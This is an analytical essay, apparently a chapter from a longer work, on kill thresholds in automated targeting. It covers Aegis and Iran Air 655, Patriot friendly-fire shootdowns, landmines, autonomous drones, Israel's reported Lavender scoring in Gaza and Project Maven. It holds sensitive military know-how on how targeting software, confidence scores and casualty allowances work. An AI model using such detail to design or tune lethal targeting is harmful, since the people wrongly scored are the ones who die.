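An air-defence crew may have a minute to decide whether a dot on a screen is a missile, an enemy jet or an airliner, whereas the drone crew in Kabul followed Zemari Ahmadi for about eight hours before killing him. Engineers therefore built thresholds into air defences decades before the NSA scored phone records. Two of these systems, the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot, were involved in killing the wrong people, and official inquiries examined how it happened.

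### From a radar track to a launch

An air-defence radar repeatedly measures an object's position, and a computer works out its speed, height and course. The system also sends a coded radio query, called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which transponders on friendly aircraft answer automatically. Software can then compare the results with stored criteria. An object that falls steeply at several times the speed of sound is probably a ballistic missile. One that dives towards the radar and doesn't answer the query may be an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Patriot's operators see the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon shows the object's category, but not necessarily how narrowly the object met the criteria.

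Patriot has two operating modes, which John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system won't fire unless an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Both modes can use the same criteria, but if the operator is too confused or distracted to act, the system won't launch in semi-automatic mode and will in automatic mode.

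Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets, and Hawley thinks the Army never fully grasped the difference.

### Why a missile defender accepts more false alarms

In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that the system's timing became less accurate the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long.

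A false negative of this kind can kill so many people that it justifies a low threshold. Suppose that a missed missile kills 28 people, a mistaken launch kills the two crew of a friendly jet, and every death counts equally. Under the rule from decision theory, the defender should fire when the chance of a missile exceeds 2 / (2 + 28), or about 7 per cent. If a false alarm would only waste an interceptor on empty sky, the threshold is lower still. The defender also can't keep watching for another day, as someone planning to bomb a suspected fighter at home often can.

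Under the same rule, a captain needs much more certainty before firing when the object could be an airliner. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors. If a captain is choosing between another loss of 37 and the deaths of 290 passengers and crew, the threshold is 290 / (290 + 37), or 89 per cent. It would be lower if he feared losing his whole ship or gave his crew's lives extra weight. But self-defence doesn't by itself justify firing on weak evidence.

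### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft and displayed their details, but the crew had to judge what type of aircraft they were.

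Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, whose findings appeared in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's accounts.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | 7,800 feet and descending |
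| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III only, which civil and military aircraft both use | Also Mode II, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles off centre | Not flying along the airway as airliners usually did |

The "F-14" identification came from an operator who had pointed his IFF equipment at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas. The equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it aimed near the airport for almost 90 seconds. It apparently picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague labelled the airliner an F-14 on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers. When one officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

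Rogers received correct heights until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have misread his display, or read out the distance, which was falling, and been misheard. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer was convinced he was watching an attack and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Another crew member clearly remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty concluded was the airliner's height as it fell, half a minute after a missile hit it.

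Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He also found that Rogers had acted prudently given what his crew told him, and recommended no disciplinary action. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had at first repeated the crew's errors to the public, saying that the aircraft had been diving, outside its air corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three.

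The machine's data were correct and the people misread them, but the system's design made the data hard to use. The large screens couldn't show height, so Rogers or an adviser had to look for it on a smaller display during a gun battle. After visiting a mock-up, Crowe recommended a display that separated crucial information from the rest. *Machine Failing* goes further and argues that the way contractors and procurement officials developed the software set the crew up to fail.

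Crowe doubted that the errors had changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came".

If Crowe was right, the most important threshold was the one for removing the label "assumed hostile". More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and their pilots had no way of knowing what evidence would satisfy a warship's crew. The ship had broadcast warnings, but Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't monitoring the civilian distress channel during his climb, and the wording didn't make clear which aircraft was being warned. An airliner that hadn't heard the warnings would be as silent as an attacker ignoring them. On the nearby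 frigate USS Sides, crew members took the aircraft for a pilgrim flight and the captain judged it no threat, though it wasn't heading for his ship.

Fogarty proposed that American forces should in future presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran was harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 was climbing to its assigned height of 14,000 feet, so it would still have been suspect under this rule. Fogarty's superior rejected the proposal because talks were already under way through the international civil aviation body. Airlines could at least have used a published height to stay safe, whereas the term "assumed hostile" gave them no such guidance.

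### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence crews mostly trusted the system when it was wrong. It classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery shot the aircraft down, killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, said the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and a jet descending to land could meet them. The board also thought the Army should have used much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

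After the Tornado's loss, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby so that they could check again before firing. That safeguard failed in the F/A-18 incident. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so once a launcher was ready, it fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

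The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

American units made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so their precision was 82 per cent. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005 per cent. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate per observation was lower still. Nearly one engagement in five was still a mistake, because real missiles were so rare. At odds of 4,000 to 1 against, a precision of 90 per cent requires a likelihood ratio of about 36,000, nearly six times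 the ratio implied by the SKYNET slides.

The Board found that the military's IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with little information from other radars. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It proposed giving operators more control.

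Crews also needed training to use that control. Officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, wrote that the problem began earlier, when test findings that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked never reached the training courses. The prevailing culture stressed "trusting the system without question", and an Army inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

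Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. Twelve years after the Board's report, he was sceptical that operators could supervise such a system reliably. People are bad at watching a screen for hours when nothing happens and then making the right decision in a minute, and an untrained crew leaves the system effectively automatic. Experiments on automation bias have since tested that tendency more directly. Hawley still supports a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, when operators who check every track could be overwhelmed.

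### Landmines

A landmine also has a threshold, but it is triggered by pressure, without anyone classifying the target. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under roughly ten kilograms or more, and most anti-vehicle mines need well over a hundred. A higher threshold spares people on foot, but no threshold can distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or an army lorry from a bus, because weight has almost nothing to do with whether a person or vehicle is a lawful target.

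The precision of a minefield therefore depends on who walks across it. Most of those who set off mines during an attack may be soldiers, but once the front moves and families return, nearly all the victims will be civilians, even though the trigger hasn't changed. The Landmine Monitor, an annual count by campaigners, recorded at least 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2023. Civilians made up 84 per cent of those whose status was known.

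Most countries have joined a 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. It defines them by what sets them off: the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people takes a similar approach. Operators can switch off air defences when the threat passes or many airliners are flying, but they cannot switch off most mines, so a threshold chosen for one week of fighting may still apply decades later.

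### Drones that finish an attack alone

Jamming in Ukraine often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so by 2025 both sides were using drones that could complete an attack without that link. In the most common arrangement, the pilot selects a target on video and software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres. The software has to keep following the same patch of the image but doesn't need to recognise what it shows, so it will also follow a civilian van if the pilot has selected one.

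In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. That is a large military gain, but the figures measure how often drones hit the targets they were sent to hit, not how often those targets were the right ones.

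Recognition matters much more if a drone, or a loitering munition that circles while it searches, chooses the target itself. Detection software typically draws a box around each object in an image and gives it a label and a confidence score. If the software attacks on its own, the minimum score it accepts as a match is the threshold for killing. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets on its own, and published details of the drone's onboard computer. That account comes from Russia's enemy, and having a suitable computer doesn't show how often the drone has attacked targets that no pilot chose.

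The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had carried out some autonomous attacks. This is the company's own claim, and the number of types doesn't show how often the drone misidentifies targets. Neither Saker nor the V2U's makers appear to have published the confidence score at which their drones attack, or an independently tested false-positive rate.

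Even a good detector could be dangerous. Suppose a drone searches an area with one tank and 200 civilian vehicles and attacks the first vehicle it identifies as a tank. It looks at each vehicle once, in random order. It has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the tank and a 1 per cent chance of mistaking any given civilian vehicle for a tank. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 60 per cent chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle. The same settings might be acceptable on a stretch of front with no civilians.

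### What carries over to scoring people

An army that scores people using criteria from another war faces the same problem that led to the Tornado's loss, because a pattern of calls that was suspicious in one country may be ordinary in the next. Flight 655 also shows how a label can affect the evidence that follows it. Once colleagues have seen "F-14" or "militant" on a screen, their agreement isn't independent confirmation, so a reviewer needs to know what the label was based on.

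A missile defender may have to fire on a 10 per cent chance that a target is hostile, because people could die within a minute. That reasoning doesn't justify a low threshold for striking a suspected fighter asleep at home. Planned strikes are rarely that urgent, and if his file gets only three minutes of attention, it is usually because a headquarters has decided to work at that speed.

People are also harder to classify than missiles. A ballistic missile follows a trajectory few other things in the sky share, while a fighter and his civilian brother can make the same calls and drive the same roads. Planners can give friendly aircraft transponders and safe corridors, as the Defense Science Board recommended for aircraft returning from missions, but civilians have no transponder to show they aren't fighters.

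Mistakes are also harder to discover in strikes on individuals than in air defence. When Patriot crews shot down allied aircraft, the wreckage and missing airmen made the mistake obvious, and tapes from the Vincennes showed within weeks that the crew's account was wrong. When a bomb kills a shopkeeper at home who was wrongly marked as a target, the army may record him as a fighter.

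## What happened when scores were used to choose people in Gaza?

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israel's army had used software called Lavender to score almost everyone in Gaza, and that the software had marked as many as 37,000 people as potential bombing targets. His investigation, *‘Lavender’* (2024), was a joint project of +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. He relied mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. The military denies much of what they said.

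The same day, the Guardian published *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), which also describes a database that had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets. But +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the second report doesn't independently confirm the first.

There are still reasons to take the six officers seriously. They were describing their own conduct, and some of them defended it. They also disagree about dates and numbers, which makes it less likely that they coordinated their accounts but also makes the events harder to reconstruct.

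They say the army changed its policy before it turned to scores. In earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army was prepared to kill at home with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against him, find his house and work out when he was there. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people instead of a few dozen. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, and officers couldn't investigate so many people individually.

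### How Lavender scored people

According to the sources, engineers gave Lavender data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned which features those people had in common and looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Nobody has published evidence that these ratings were calibrated, so a rating of 80 may not have meant an 80 per cent chance.

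Lavender's features may resemble those in a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, which describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. The book's examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address frequently. War makes the last two much more common among civilians. Hundreds of thousands of people fled their homes in the first weeks, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians in wartime change phones "all the time".

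A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely in the training data, which included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whose jobs include rescuing people from bombed buildings. Software trained on a rescue worker's calls will pick out other people who make similar calls, many of them civilians. The sources said Lavender wrongly marked police officers, rescue workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

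Someone also had to decide what rating was high enough. In a 2023 lecture, a colonel who ran Unit 8200's data science and AI centre said that his team had ranked the results of a system the army used in 2021 and set the threshold. He stressed that people made the final decisions.

None of the six officers gave the threshold for Lavender, but a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the army lowered it on days when too few people had a high enough rating, because superiors were shouting for more targets. He said that 37,000 was the peak, and that the number depended on "where you set the bar" for a Hamas operative. When the army defined the term more broadly, the software flagged civil defence workers and police officers, who in his view didn't really endanger soldiers.

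If B. is right, whether the army targeted a man could depend on how many other targets it had left. If the threshold was 80 on Monday and the army lowered it to 70 on Tuesday, a man rated 75 would become a target although nobody had learned anything new about him.

### Where the 90 per cent came from

The sources say that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that Lavender had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

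The 90 per cent figure is therefore an estimate of precision. Commentators often confuse it with the threshold and assume that Israel bombed people whom Lavender rated 90 or above. Precision can be well above or below the threshold. For example, a list of everyone rated 60 or above could be 90 per cent correct.

If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. A sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so even if everyone in the sample was checked correctly, the total number wrongly marked could range from roughly 2,400 to 5,000.

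A precision of 90 per cent would be a strong result. An Israeli military database from 2025 lists 47,653 people as active in the two groups' military wings, or about 2 per cent of Gaza's population. To reach 90 per cent precision at that base rate, Lavender would have needed a likelihood ratio of about 425. If only Gaza's adult men, perhaps 600,000 people, were plausible candidates, the base rate would be about 8 per cent and the required ratio about 104, which is still far above Pollanen's estimate for pretrial tools.

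But there are good reasons to doubt that the figure held for the whole list. The army took its sample at one moment, and the threshold kept changing. Suppose the list had 20,000 names when the staff checked it, 2,000 of them wrong, and the army later lowered the threshold to add 17,000 people, of whom 70 per cent were fighters. The additions would include 5,100 wrong names, and precision across the whole list would fall from 90 to 81 per cent.

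It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Abraham writes that they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere he treats the other 10 per cent as people who were not in Hamas's military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so a policeman or a ministry clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the staff relied on files that labelled rescue workers as operatives, they would have counted some of Lavender's errors as correct.

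We also can't infer from the 3,700 figure how many people the army killed by mistake. The army did not attack all 37,000 potential targets, and analysts may have removed some of the wrong names. Other mistakes could happen after the sample check, for example if a correctly identified fighter gave his phone to someone else.

### What officers checked before a strike

For suspected junior militants, the sources say, the only identity check was whether the target was a man. The army assumed that neither group had women in its military wing, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. gave each target 20 seconds, which he spent checking whether the person's voice was male or female. He said this doesn't take long. If the voice was male, he could approve the bombing, subject to an estimate of civilian casualties.

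Such a check misses most mistakes. If one in five of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, the check would spare those 740 women and leave 2,960 men on the list. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". All of these people could pass the voice check.

The process was once much slower. The officers said that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser had to approve it, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. One source who defended the new process said that a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time, and that in war there is no time to build a case against everyone.

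The numbers don't fully support him. Working ten hours a day, 100 officers could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in 37 days. The list kept changing, and those officers had other work. But the army proposed to bomb most of the targets in their homes, so it could have reviewed and attacked fewer of them each day.

B. made a better argument for the software, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said that everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October. A grieving officer might have chosen worse targets than Lavender did, but people in the same state of mind were also choosing the threshold and deciding how many bystanders they could kill. All six officers said that the attack had greatly influenced those rules.

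### From a name to a house

To find the people on the list, officers entered their names into tracking software, including a tool called "Where's Daddy?" that alerted an officer when a marked person entered his family home. The sources said the army preferred to attack people there because its surveillance systems could easily link each person to a house. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

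An alert showed that a target had come home, but he could leave again before the bomb fell. In Abraham's article, an officer describes a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were inside.

Officers could be wrong about where a man was, as well as about whether he was a fighter and still had his phone. Checking again just before the strike would remove much of the doubt about his location. The sources said that officers did this only sometimes.

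It isn't clear how long the army worked this way. One source, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after only a week or two, mainly to save bombs. But the others said the army didn't approve the automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war. Another said that the tracking list expanded to tens of thousands some weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. If E. is right, Lavender's lists may have led to far fewer strikes than one would expect from the figure of 37,000. The sources agreed that by April 2024 the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets to bomb in their homes, partly because of American pressure.

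### How many bystanders the army would accept

The officers also described casualty allowances that depended on the target's rank.

| Target | Civilian deaths the army would reportedly accept |
|---|---|
| Low-ranking fighter, earlier wars | None |
| Low-ranking fighter, early in this war | 15 or 20, depending on the source |
| Battalion or brigade commander | More than 100 on several occasions |
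| Ayman Nofal, commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade | About 300 |

B. said the allowance for junior targets fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. The lower allowance, B. said, made it hard to attack when a whole family was at home. For comparison, Abraham cites an American general who said the allowance was typically zero for a low-level commander in the war against Islamic State, and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

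Software estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. According to the sources, it started with the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced that by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. A house with ten residents in a half-empty neighbourhood counted as five people. But families tend to leave together, so the house was more likely to contain ten people or nobody than five. The army was also bombing it because the target had just come home, which made it more likely that his family was there too. A strike allowed to kill up to five civilians could be approved and kill ten. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

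These allowances could lead to far more civilian deaths than Lavender's errors. Suppose the army bombs ten houses, each containing one marked man and five bystanders, and kills everyone. If nine of the ten men are fighters, 51 civilians die. With perfect identification, the army would not have bombed the tenth house and six of those civilians would have lived, but the other 45 would still have died.

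The choice of bomb increased the danger to bystanders. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save expensive ones. The army would reportedly spare a junior target in a high-rise, because killing him there required an expensive bomb that could destroy a single floor. If he was in a smaller building, the army could flatten it with everyone inside.

The sources also say that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior targets. It learned whether the building had collapsed, but often not whom it had killed. Officers would therefore have had no routine way to find out whether the 90 per cent figure was still accurate.

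### The military's account

The Israeli military gave its fullest reply in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military says that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and that it produces up-to-date information about members of armed groups and is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. The military also denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

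The military's directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and the military's own restrictions, so they don't allow an attack based solely on an entry in the database. They also require commanders to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target. The military says it doesn't make these assessments by category, which contradicts the officers' claim that a fixed allowance applied to all suspected junior militants.

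The military also says it chooses munitions with civilians in mind, that most of those it uses are guided, and that aircraft can release unguided bombs with high precision. It says it investigates exceptional incidents, and it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It blames Hamas for placing fighters and weapons among civilians. The six officers partly agreed, but said the army often bombed suspected militants in homes where there was no military activity.

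The military did not deny using Lavender. UPI (2024) reported on 7 April that its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using it to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets before operations. An early RUSI commentary supports the official account of human control, stating that military lawyers must approve every target, even if there are hundreds in a day.

The military's denial that it uses any system to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the colonel's lecture. His slides, which +972 obtained, showed software that learned the features of known Hamas members and rated other Palestinians by their similarity to them. Such a rating is a prediction in the ordinary sense, even if it only ranks people for an analyst to check and doesn't itself identify them as terrorists. The military could still reply that the lecture concerned a different system.

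The military has been more open about the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), an AI system that marks buildings from which the army says militants operate. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, and that the military said AI had selected many of them. The military claimed that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory" in a +972 report that The Conversation later quoted.

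### What outsiders can and can't check

Despite the denials, the two accounts of Lavender agree on several points. In both, the military used a tool that combined intelligence from many sources to help analysts find suspected members of armed groups, and a person approved each target. Both sides also accept that the law permits attacks on members of Hamas's military wing and that Israel used some unguided bombs.

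Much of the remaining conflict arises because the military's statement describes what directives require of analysts, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be true if officers ignored the directives or thought that hearing a male voice was an adequate examination. The officers' claim that the army formally authorised them to adopt Lavender's lists is harder to reconcile with the military's account.

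Outsiders can't check the ratings, the threshold, the sample behind the 90 per cent or the number of strikes that began with Lavender. Noah Sylvia writes in his RUSI commentary that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems. GRIP (2025) likewise notes that relatively little is known about the data these tools use or how they process it. But Human Rights Watch (2024) was able to base its study of Israeli digital tools partly on personal data about Gaza residents that the military had put online, apparently in error.

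Linking an individual death to a score is even harder. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) investigated strikes that it attributes to Lavender, including one that killed the relatives of a man named Obeid. Survivors can establish who died and whether the dead had any link to an armed group. But a mistaken informant or an intercepted call could also have led to the strike, and only the military's file would show what did.

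### The orders of October 2023

The strongest independent evidence concerns the casualty allowances. Patrick Kingsley and colleagues at the New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. They reported in December 2024 that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, within hours of the attack, Israel's military leaders issued an order allowing mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier Gaza wars, officers were sometimes allowed to risk killing up to five civilians, and only rarely ten or more.

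The next day, another order let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and commanders removed that limit two days later. The Times also found that the military often used phone activity across a neighbourhood to estimate the risk to civilians, instead of watching the building itself. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said it had acted lawfully.

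This supports the account of the officer who told Abraham that the allowance was 20. It also changes the apparent role of the software, because the order came about two weeks before the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Commanders had already decided to pursue junior fighters and accept many more civilian deaths, and the scores gave them more people to apply those rules to.

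### The database of dead fighters

In August 2025, Abraham, working with the Guardian, published figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported that the database named 47,653 people the military considered active in the two groups' military wings. By May 2025, it listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all.

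Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. If those 8,900 were the only fighters among them, 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. Leaving out the fighters counted as probably dead raises the civilian share to 86 per cent.

Both numbers in this calculation are uncertain. The database omits fighters whom the military killed but couldn't name, and people who joined the fighting without belonging to either group. These omissions would make the civilian share too high, but the health ministry may have missed many deaths, which could make the share too low. In January 2025 Israel's departing chief of staff claimed that 20,000 militants were dead. Even if that was right, about 62 per cent of the 53,000 were civilians.

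The intelligence sources considered the database much more reliable than such public claims because it attached specific evidence to the name of each fighter recorded as certainly dead. Earlier totals had relied largely on commanders' reports. One source said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". An officer in Rafah said that a battalion there had recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, although only two had been armed. Such mislabeling would corrupt any targeting system trained on those records.

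The military confirmed that the database exists. It didn't dispute the journalists' figures in its first reply to them. Three weeks later it asked to rephrase that reply and called the figures incorrect, without explaining why.

The 83 per cent covers all the killing in the war, including ground fighting and strikes that had nothing to do with scores, so it doesn't measure Lavender's error rate. An army that identified every target correctly but killed five bystanders with each one would produce the same figure. Later deaths are even weaker evidence about Lavender. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reported data from ACLED, an independent conflict monitor, on deaths after Israel resumed its offensive in March 2025. According to the officers, the mass bombing of junior militants at home had ended at least a year earlier.

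But the database could help the military test Lavender. Sources said its names came from Hamas and Islamic Jihad documents that the army had acquired, though the journalists couldn't verify this. If the army obtained those documents after it trained Lavender, analysts could check how many of the 37,000 people appear in them, and whether people just above the threshold appear less often than those with the highest ratings. Captured membership lists can be incomplete or out of date, but they would be a better test than the files used to train Lavender. The military hasn't published such a comparison.

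## What has AI-assisted targeting changed in American operations?

The clearest change is that American forces can find and approve targets many times faster than they could before 2017, when the Pentagon started Project Maven to apply AI to drone video. It is much harder to tell whether they now kill fewer civilians by mistake, because the military has published very little about how accurate the software is.

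Much of what outsiders know comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026). In the podcast episode *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), she told host Jon Bateman that in one case five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Google was Maven's first main partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over.

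### From a yellow box to a strike

Maven's image recognition is a set of models that pick out objects such as vehicles and people in video and satellite images. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform, a live map that combines those detections with intercepted signals and other data. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

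CSIS describes how an operator gets from a detection to a strike. When a model detects something that resembles, say, a missile launcher, a labelled yellow box appears around it on the screen. A person is supposed to confirm the label. The operator can then select the object as a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

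Some links between these steps no longer need a person. By 2023 Maven could send fire missions directly to the Army's artillery software in real operations, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Rozouvan talked to Palantir in May 2026 and reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that a person can approve a target and leave the software to connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

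The models also give each detection a confidence score, according to Vision of Humanity, a peace-research institute's website. Detection software normally has a display threshold, a minimum score below which it draws no box. No public document appears to give Maven's display threshold or to show whether operators can change it, whether they see the scores, or whether anyone has checked the scores' calibration.

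This setting matters even if a person checks every box, because the display leaves out any detection that scores below the threshold. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.4 to a shape beside the launcher that may be a person. If the display threshold is 0.5, the operator sees a box around the launcher but none around the shape. A high threshold reduces false alarms about launchers, but using one for people hides bystanders the operator needs to know about. A careful headquarters would set the threshold much lower for possible civilians than for possible targets. Public sources don't show whether American headquarters do this.

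### How often is the image recognition right?

Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects such as tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time. These are the best-known figures, and no newer recognition rate appears to be public. CSIS writes that the Smart System has "improved dramatically" since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but that assessment measured how much work a small team could do, not recognition accuracy.

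The 60 per cent seems to be the share of real objects that Maven identified, and doesn't measure how often Maven put a box around something harmless. According to *The world this wiki*, a personal website that points to Manson's book, Maven still produced about ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. If that rate held across 100 square kilometres containing 50 tanks, Maven would find 30 of the tanks and draw 1,000 wrong boxes, so its precision would be about 3 per cent. That is tolerable only if an analyst can dismiss a wrong detection, such as a tractor, in about two seconds.

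Accuracy also varies widely with the setting. According to the same website, models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where the background was jungle instead of dust. Airwars notes that snow, thick foliage and decoys also reduce accuracy. The 60 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for Iran or Somalia, where accuracy could be higher or lower.

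Engineers can correct some of these failures quickly. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to snow or tanks. Manson told Bateman that the Americans gathered more satellite images, called the technology companies for better algorithms and retrained the models overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to detect objects. Because models can change this quickly, an accuracy figure may be out of date within weeks.

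### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

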